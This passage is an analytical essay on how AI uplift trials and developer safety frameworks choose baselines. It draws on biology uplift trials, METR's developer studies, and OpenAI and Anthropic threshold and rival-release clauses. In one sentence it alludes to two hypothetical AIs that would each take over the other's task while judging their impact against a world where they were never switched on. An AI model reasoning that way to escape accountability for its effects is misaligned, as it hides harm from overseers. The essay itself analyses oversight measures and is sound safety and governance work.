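A government that wants to know whether AI has made an attack easier needs the control in the first row. The control in the last row is more useful to a company deciding whether to release a new model when the earlier one will stay available anyway. But a series of trials that each used the previous model as the control could miss a large change. If each of nine successive models multiplied the success rate by 1.1, the rate would rise from 25% to 59%. Someone Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this the "boiling frog" problem.

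The control group's success rate also limits how large the ratio can get. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials to be big enough to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and give a ratio of 5 as an example. If 25% of the controls succeed, the ratio can't exceed 4 even if everyone with AI succeeds. A ratio of 5 is possible only if at most 20% of the controls succeed, so allowing them more resources can make that ratio impossible.

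### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in a real laboratory. The participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone on five tasks that used safe materials to simulate parts of the process of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm.

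The controls could use search engines, scientific databases, online textbooks and YouTube. The researchers blocked AI tools, including AI search summaries, on the study laptops and the network. The controls could read discussion forums but not post on them, and they had no email or messaging. People in the AI arm had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before random assignment, so the course could not give one arm an advantage.

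Besides denying the control group AI, these rules stopped both groups from asking other people for help, which a novice who got stuck could still do in a world without AI. The trial therefore measured what AI adds for somebody working alone, the case the researchers wanted to simulate. AI might add less for somebody with a knowledgeable friend.

| Outcome | AI arm | Control arm | Ratio | Uncertainty |
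|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| The same, among people who completed the study | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

P is the probability of seeing an advantage for the AI arm at least this large if AI made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when P is below 0.05.

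The first row was the main outcome, and it depends on only nine successes, four with AI and five without. Its interval is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate to a quarter or more than doubling it. So the trial didn't show that AI was useless, although a fivefold increase looks unlikely. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% among controls and 40.4% with AI. Because so few controls succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

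The other results point towards a modest benefit. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But the researchers chose the pooled analysis in the last row after seeing how few people had finished. The third row leaves out people who missed too many sessions, which can undo the balance from random assignment. This is probably a small problem here, since the exclusion removed 13 people from one arm and 12 from the other.

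The control arm's results were also useful on their own. In an essay on the website of METR, which evaluates AI systems, one of the people who ran the trial writes that experts had disagreed about how much novices could do in a laboratory, and that later trials can now build on a measured figure.

Participants' guesses about how they would have done in the other group were less useful. Between the second and eighth weeks, the control group became more confident that AI would have helped them, while the group with AI became less confident that it was helping.

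### Biology questions and written plans

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study done entirely on computers, found much larger effects. It gave novices eight sets of biology tasks relevant to security, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, worked on longer problems, usually one each, either with AI or without. The controls could use the internet but no language models, and they searched through Google's "Web" tab to avoid its AI summaries.

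Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. But the interval is for an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Dividing 17% by 5% gives about 3.4. The gap between the two measures can be wider at higher success rates. In the invented trial, success rates of 60% and 25% give a ratio of 2.4 but an odds ratio of 4.5. Anyone comparing trials therefore has to check which measure each one uses.

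People with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. On a test of virology troubleshooting, for example, they scored 27.7% and the controls scored 5.1%. The exception was a long design problem, on which people with AI scored 53.4% and the controls 58.2%. The researchers had given everyone the published paper that the problem was based on, so nobody had to search for it. Zhang and colleagues think this is why AI gave no advantage. If they are right, a single document can change the measured uplift as much as the choice of AI model can. But the explanation is uncertain, because the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

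Another weakness of the design is that the ten people who answered written questions switched between conditions in a fixed pattern, not at random. Using the same people in both conditions rules out differences in ability as the explanation, but ten people is a small sample for generalising to novices.

Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, published in 2025, tested a different skill. Participants wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons, and graders scored the plans. Vaccaro and colleagues list these results in a review of public uplift studies:

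| Model | Ratio to controls | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.5 | No |

The review records that different people worked in each condition, but it lists the sample size as "not provided" and gives no intervals. It has columns for the task, design and result, but not for what the control group could use. These omissions matter because, according to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's uplift trials contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

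The same review lists a significant ratio of 2.1 from Anthropic's earlier report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for the same kind of task. In the later trial, the ratio for that model was 1.5. The difference could come from chance, the participants, the grading or the control arm, and the ratios alone can't show which.

### Why the results differ

The control arm probably explains little of the gap between the laboratory trial and the computer-based study, because both let the controls use the internet and tried to remove AI from it. The models don't explain much either. Both studies offered OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, although only 11% of participants in the computer-based study used Opus 4.

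The tasks differed much more. A language model can answer a written question by itself, and the best model working alone outscored novices with AI on most of the tests that Zhang and colleagues used. In the laboratory, a person still had to do the work by hand. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text only describes.

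The choice of outcome widened the gap. On the laboratory trial's main measure, a person succeeded only by finishing three hard tasks. Somebody who used AI to get much further than the controls but failed at the last step counted the same as somebody who never started. When Hong and colleagues counted intermediate steps, the advantage of AI became visible. A graded plan or a set of separate questions gives credit for such partial progress.

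So the two results are compatible if AI helps people work out what to do more than it helps them do it. That seems the most likely explanation, but there were only nine successes in the laboratory, so chance may account for part of the gap.

The Claude Opus 4 trial's ratio of 2.5 is harder to explain. Its task was written, which fits a larger ratio, but Vaccaro and colleagues also list two written-task trials from 2024 that found no significant uplift. A trial by the research institute RAND with 15 teams had a ratio of 0.94, and one by OpenAI with 100 people had a ratio of 1.15. Both used older models, so better models may explain the higher ratio, but a weaker control arm would also produce it.

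### AI in the control arm

The control group in an uplift trial may have the AI on their phones, whereas controls in a drug trial usually can't get the drug. Researchers call it contamination when controls use the AI they are supposed to do without.

Members of the control group may use AI without meaning to cheat. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting evaluations (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), warns that search engines increasingly include AI and that AI now writes some of what people find online. Participants may also ask a chatbot about the task after they go home. Even controls who never use AI may learn something from a friend in the treatment arm, which Paskov and colleagues treat separately as a spillover.

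Return to the invented trial, in which 60% succeed with AI and 25% without. If a share c of the controls secretly use AI, and do as well with it as the AI arm, the success rate in the control arm becomes

0.25 + 0.35c

If a fifth of the control group use AI, 32% of the group succeed and the ratio falls from 2.4 to 1.9. If 43% use it, 40% succeed and the ratio is 1.5. This matches the ratio for today's internet in the earlier table, so the researchers could not tell from the success rates alone whether their controls had cheated.

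Researchers who know how many controls used AI can correct for it. In the example where a fifth of the controls used AI, everyone in the AI arm did, so the arms differ by 80 percentage points in AI use. Dividing the 28-point difference in success by 0.8 gives the true difference of 35 points. This works only if assignment to the AI arm affects people's results solely by changing whether they use AI, and if AI helps everyone about equally.

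Contamination of the control group generally makes AI look less helpful than it is. In a safety trial, underestimating AI's help is more dangerous than overestimating it. But an AI summary in a search result is contamination only if the researchers want to measure AI's total effect. If they want to measure what a new model adds to the tools people already have, the control group should have access to the summary, because blocking it would exaggerate the uplift.

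Hong and colleagues put the two arms in separate rooms, gave everyone restricted laptops and banned homework. In the exit survey, four of the 76 controls reported using AI occasionally, and leaving them out didn't change any conclusion. This is reassuring, although it depends on people admitting that they broke the rules. Paskov and colleagues report one way to encourage honesty, an "amnesty" after the trial in which people can admit without penalty to using AI.

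Zhang and colleagues logged AI use on their own platform but couldn't rule out use elsewhere. They argue that most of the people answering written questions had little reason to cheat, because they were hourly staff with no bonus for good results. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a realistic trial should pay people for succeeding, because real attackers may be highly motivated, but that a bonus also gives the control group a reason to use AI.

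Participants in the control group always know they are in it, because there is no placebo for a chatbot. Some may try less hard as a result, which would inflate the measured uplift. The officials who asked an oracle a question and got no answer also knew that something was missing.

### Reporting the comparison

Most of the STREAM standard concerns tests of AI models on their own, but McCaslin and colleagues added preliminary guidance on uplift trials after interviewing people who had run them. They ask researchers to report how they recruited participants, what AI training the participants received, which models they used and whether the safeguards were on. They also ask researchers to report how they tried to prevent contamination and any notable cases in which it still happened.

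*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 guidelines. One is that researchers should record actual AI use with tools such as activity logs, instead of assuming that participants followed their assignment. The main analysis should still compare people by the arm they were assigned to, with a correction for non-compliance as a check. Another is that both arms should have the same interface apart from the AI features, so that a better screen layout doesn't count as uplift.

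The most useful proposal for comparing baselines is a template for stating results, with slots for the people and the task, the kind of AI access, the effect size and its interval, the counterfactual, and the length of the study. The main laboratory result fits it easily. Over eight weeks, novices attempting three laboratory tasks with access to mid-2025 models had 0.79 times the completion rate (interval 0.24 to 2.62) of novices using an internet from which researchers had blocked AI. The review by Vaccaro and colleagues gives a ratio of 2.5 for Claude Opus 4 without an interval or a counterfactual.

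The proposals disagree about how strong the evidence should be. *Principles and Guidelines* asks for P below 0.005 before anyone claims a new effect, to keep false findings out of a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the usual 0.05 and want trials with at least a 95% chance of detecting an effect that matters, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. The cell-growing result among people who completed the laboratory trial had P = 0.025, which meets the 0.05 threshold but not the 0.005 one. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects both approaches and argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour, not test whether uplift exists.

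For trials meant to detect danger, Vaccaro and colleagues seem to have the better argument. A stricter threshold makes a real effect easier to miss unless the trial is also larger, and the laboratory trial, which cost $1.9 million, was already too small to answer its main question at the looser threshold.

The people whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested standard sets of permitted tools for common settings. They also said that researchers should choose the control arm based on the decision the trial is meant to inform.

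### Developers who won't work without AI

A control arm also needs willing participants, and METR had trouble finding them when it tried to repeat a trial of software developers.

The original trial, which used data from February to June 2025, studied experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. Developers described each task before starting it, and the researchers then randomly decided whether AI was allowed. The control condition was therefore the same developer doing other tasks without AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with an interval from 2% to 39%.

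In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these estimates the following February:

| Trial and developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, developers from the first trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
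| Late 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR regards the later estimates as unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also made people less willing to take part.

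A trial can understate the benefit of AI if developers withhold the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, five of them take 9 hours each and the other five take 2, so the total falls from 100 hours to 55, a saving of 45%. If the developer submits only the first five, to avoid spending 10 hours on a task that takes 2 with AI, the trial measures a saving of 10%. Random assignment can't correct this, because the developer withholds the other tasks before assignment.

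METR thinks that its figures probably understate the true speedup for these developers and that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls the data only very weak evidence of how much faster. It was also hard to count the hours of developers who worked on something else while an AI agent ran, and some developers produced work of different quality with and without AI.

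The no-AI condition may also mean something different now than it did in early 2025, when it was closer to how many developers already worked. Someone who now relies on AI every day loses a familiar tool, which one developer compared to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Their skills may also be weaker than before, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggested.

METR is considering other designs. Shorter and better-paid experiments might persuade more people to accept the control condition. Giving all developers the same fixed tasks would stop them from holding tasks back, but the tasks would no longer be their own work. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would also make developers less selective about which tasks they submit, but METR expects more of them to refuse.

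Questionnaires avoid the problem of recruiting controls, because each person imagines the work without AI. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that people estimated AI tools made their work a median of 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. For March 2025, which falls within the period when METR's first trial measured a slowdown, they estimated 1.3 times. The two results don't contradict each other, because the survey covered different people and asked about value, not speed. But METR has reasons to doubt the size of these estimates. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group surveyed, possibly because they knew how far developers' impressions had differed from measured results before.

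## Baseline years and rival models in safety frameworks

AI developers use uplift results to decide how strongly to protect a model before releasing it. Several publish safety frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. Textbooks and search engines also help people who want to build a weapon, so a developer has to decide what to compare a model's help with. It could choose the tools of a past year, the tools people have today, or the models that rivals have already released.

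### The tools of 2021 and the models of 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". ChatGPT came out in 2022, so the baseline includes search engines and online textbooks but no popular chatbots.

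OpenAI first runs automated tests on each new frontier model. If the results are unclear, it can add slower studies, such as laboratory work with human participants. An internal committee then judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, the model needs stronger safeguards before release.

The wording gives an exact year but no figure for how much help is "meaningful". It also specifies which tools the person without the model has, but not which other tools the person with the model has. If the person with the model also has today's internet, better instructional videos and cheaper laboratory equipment would count towards the model's uplift, but they wouldn't if that person had only the tools of 2021.

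OpenAI uses the same year to decide which risks to track. One of its criteria, which it says drew partly on Meta's framework, is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that people could not already cause it at the same scale or cost with existing tools and without frontier AI. Because the test excludes frontier AI, a risk still counts as new after a rival releases a model that also creates it.

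OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it would change the framework. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was still working on a way to codify its new practices. Between those dates, it continued to apply the existing thresholds. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, rates Astra as OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

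That level has no baseline year. It describes what a model can do without human help, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems. The standard can still move. If defenders use AI to fix the easier flaws, a model has to be more capable to break into a system that counts as hardened.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, uses a later year in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace a world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so help that those models could already give doesn't count.

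| Threshold | What the developer compares the model with |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, known biological and chemical weapons | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, AI that speeds up AI research (High) | OpenAI's researchers as they worked in 2024 |
| OpenAI, AI that speeds up AI research (Critical) | The pace of progress in 2024, as one of two tests |
| Anthropic, new biological and chemical weapons | A world with only the best models of 2023 |
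| OpenAI, cyberattacks (Critical) | Nothing, since the threshold is a list of abilities |

These baselines call for different trials. A control arm that uses the internet with AI removed comes close to the first row. For the fourth row, the control arm would need AI models from 2023, which somebody would have to keep running.

### One model, three measures of uplift

Suppose 57% of novices can complete some dangerous step with a new model (all the figures are invented). The table compares this with the share who could complete it using other tools.

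| What the novices use instead | Share who succeed | Success with the new model, relative to this |
|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 10% | 5.7 times |
| Today's search engines, which include AI answers | 50% | 1.14 times |
| A rival's released model | 55% | 1.04 times |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it meets Californian and EU law, uses two of these baselines in one scale. A model is in Tier 1 for weapons risks if it offers minimal advantage over public information or search engines, and in Tier 2 if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021. The model in the table arguably fits both descriptions, which a model could hardly have done in 2021. OpenAI would presumably put it in the higher tier, since the company reports treating models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that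 out.

As with control arms, the 2021 baseline suits a government planning its defences, and the rival's model suits a company deciding whether to release a model, provided people can easily switch to the rival's.

Fixed and moving baselines each have a fault that side-effect penalties share. A fixed year works like the starting-state baseline, and can count everything that has changed since then as the model's effect. It also becomes less informative as it ages. Once every new model and many old ones far exceed what people could do in 2021, the threshold no longer helps a developer decide which models need the most protection. A moving baseline works like the stepwise baseline. It restarts at each release, so earlier changes never count.

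### Eight small steps

Suppose a developer tightens its safeguards only when a release is over 25% more capable than the one before, and it then makes eight releases, each 10% more capable than the last.

| Release | Increase over the previous release | Capability relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.10 |
| 2 | 10% | 1.21 |
| 3 | 10% | 1.33 |
| 4 | 10% | 1.46 |
| 5 | 10% | 1.61 |
| 6 | 10% | 1.77 |
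| 7 | 10% | 1.95 |
| 8 | 10% | 2.14 |

No release comes near the limit, even though capability more than doubles across the releases. Measured from a fixed starting point, the third release would have crossed the limit. One person who runs uplift trials worried about this "boiling frog" problem.

Including rivals' models in the baseline makes the drift harder to catch. Suppose three companies take turns making the releases in the table. Each company's new model is then 33% more capable than its own last one, which would exceed the limit. But it's only 10% more capable than the best model already on the market, so if the companies use that model as the baseline, none of them ever has to act.

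The published frameworks partly guard against this. OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release against fixed thresholds, so small increases in capability eventually add up to crossing one. It makes an exception for models fine-tuned, compressed or distilled from one it has already found to be below the High level. These ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. A long chain of such models, each compared with the one before, could drift in the way the table shows.

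From October 2024, Anthropic's policy took account of accumulated changes. It required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with gains in efficiency, or after six months of accumulated improvements made after a model's initial training. The current policy instead requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all publicly deployed models. Between reports, Anthropic publishes an extra analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The point of comparison moves with each new analysis, so a series of small improvements might never trigger an extra one. The regular reports should still capture the combined effect, because Anthropic has to assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards.

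### When progress itself is the baseline

A baseline can also be a rate of progress. One way to reach Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of that automation. Anthropic compares the new rate with the rate it would have expected and with the fastest rate it has seen over an extended period without significant AI contributions.

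Doubling the speed of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, systems normally improve by a factor of 9 each year, with a factor of 3 from more computing power multiplied by a factor of 3 from better algorithms. At twice that speed, they would improve by a factor of 81 in a year.

In July 2026 Anthropic settled a question about what to do if AI tools only keep progress from slowing. Suppose AI systems have been improving ninefold each year, but this year they would have improved only threefold without AI tools, perhaps because the easy discoveries had run out. With the tools, they improve ninefold again. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without the tools, since threefold annual growth takes two years to reach ninefold, but it is no faster than in past years.

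Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold. It wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and it argues that a steady trend gives reason to expect the trend to continue. That seems right as long as the forces slowing progress keep pace with the AI tools. If those forces eased, progress could speed up quickly, and a baseline of past years would not have shown how much the research already depended on AI.

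OpenAI's Critical level for this risk uses a single baseline year, 2024. One way to reach it is for a model to produce a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that the same progress took about 20 weeks in 2024. The research in the ninefold example would probably not reach this level either, however much of the work AI was doing.

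### What a rival's release allows

Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds to what existing tools already allow. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out an influential framework for assessing it in 2024, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which covers models that developers let anyone download. An analyst using the framework identifies a threat, establishes the risk and the defences that exist without open models, and only then looks for evidence that open models increase the risk. The analyst also considers how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the assessment. Kapoor and his colleagues concluded that the research of the time was too weak to characterise the marginal risk of open models.

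Safety frameworks apply the same reasoning to competition between companies. OpenAI's 2025 framework provides for the case where another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. Such a release could raise the risk in the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards reduce it. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires for that capability if it:

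- rigorously confirms that the release has happened
- judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this.

OpenAI uses a fixed baseline for capability and a moving one for safeguards. A rival's release can't lower an OpenAI model's High capability rating, but it can affect which safeguards that rating requires. Even when this clause doesn't apply, the committee considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient.

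Fortune (2025) described the policy as a willingness to consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, and reported that the new framework divided AI safety experts. The conditions make the clause narrower than Fortune's description suggests. The last condition also appears to require OpenAI to raise its safeguards again if the rival improves its own.

Anthropic had considered the same situation earlier. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a blog post on the October 2024 version of the policy, quotes a footnote about another developer passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The main rule was still absolute at that time. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model past a threshold needed the matching safeguards before deployment, although Anthropic could use interim measures if it couldn't implement them immediately.

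Anthropic changed this rule in February 2026. It now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Its firmest promises to delay a model depend on its competitors and apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that reach the threshold for automating AI research.

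| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed |
| A competitor with weak protections has such a model too | No specific commitment to delay |

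The last row follows from the other two, but Anthropic does not list it. One careless competitor is enough to remove both promises. Anthropic adds that it would also strongly consider a pause in other situations.

Anthropic's policy also places conditions on using marginal risk as a justification. If Anthropic judges that the absolute risk from the industry is high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how that comparison affected the decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and its efforts to persuade governments to act. If the argument plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the reports cover both overall and marginal risk, so readers can see a high total even when Anthropic's own share is small.

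The clearest recent decisions were to be more cautious. When OpenAI found signs in August 2026 that Astra might be at the Critical level, it strengthened its safeguards. It had also paused one form of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It attributed the slowdown to that evidence and to a security incident involving its own models, not to anything a rival had released. In its July policy, Anthropic wrote that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, had not yet arisen.

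### If every developer makes the same argument

The case for considering rivals is strongest when an equally capable model is freely available and nobody can withdraw it. In the earlier example, withholding the new model lowers the novices' success rate only from 57% to 55%, and everyone who would have used it for good loses the benefit. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers stop, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

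But several developers can each truthfully make this argument about the same harm. Suppose the yearly chance of a major attack is 1% when no unprotected models are available and 3% when one or more are, and three companies each have one on the market.

| Who withdraws their model | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 3% |
| Any one company | 3% |
| Any two companies | 3% |
| All three | 1% |

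Each company's marginal risk is zero, although together they have tripled the danger. The same problem arose with the two AIs that would each take over the other's task, when each measured its own impact against a world where it was never switched on.

One way to divide the responsibility is to average what each company would add over every possible order of release. The first company to release adds 2 percentage points and the others add nothing, so each company's average share is two-thirds of a point, and the shares add up to the full 2 points. But this method assigns blame, and the total would still be 2 points if only one company withdrew its model.

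OpenAI's conditions prevent part of this. The first company to release an unprotected model can't use the clause, because there is no earlier release to point to. Two companies also can't keep using it against each other, since each would have to remain more protective than the other. However, both could lower their safeguards to just above those of a third company that has no such rule, so the least careful developer would set the minimum for everyone.

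The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds. If OpenAI measures the increase from a world in which the rival's model is already out, the condition repeats the marginal comparison. Small increases could also add up, as they did over the eight releases. The size of each increase depends on how easily people can replace one model with another. If 100 people would misuse a company's model and 90 of them would switch to a rival's, withholding the model stops ten people from misusing either one. If the rival's model costs more or works badly in their language, withholding stops more of them, even if the two models have identical test scores.

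Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis relative to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". This treats rivals' behavior as independent of what Anthropic does. Yet Anthropic hopes to influence the industry by setting an example, which can work only if some rivals respond. To the extent that they do, part of the risk from their models is avoidable, and the comparison should include how they would react if Anthropic paused. They might follow its example or take its customers, and their reaction is hard to predict.

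A regulator can avoid some of this by making rules for every developer at once. In the example with three companies, it would compare the first row of the table with the last and see the full difference of 2 points. Anthropic thinks the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations would probably be for third parties to oversee all the leading developers.

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI uses reference models for a more limited purpose. To avoid repeating work on near-identical models, it lets developers do less testing of a new model that is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". But if each new model could become the reference for the next, small differences might accumulate here too. The protection would then depend on how often developers do a full assessment.
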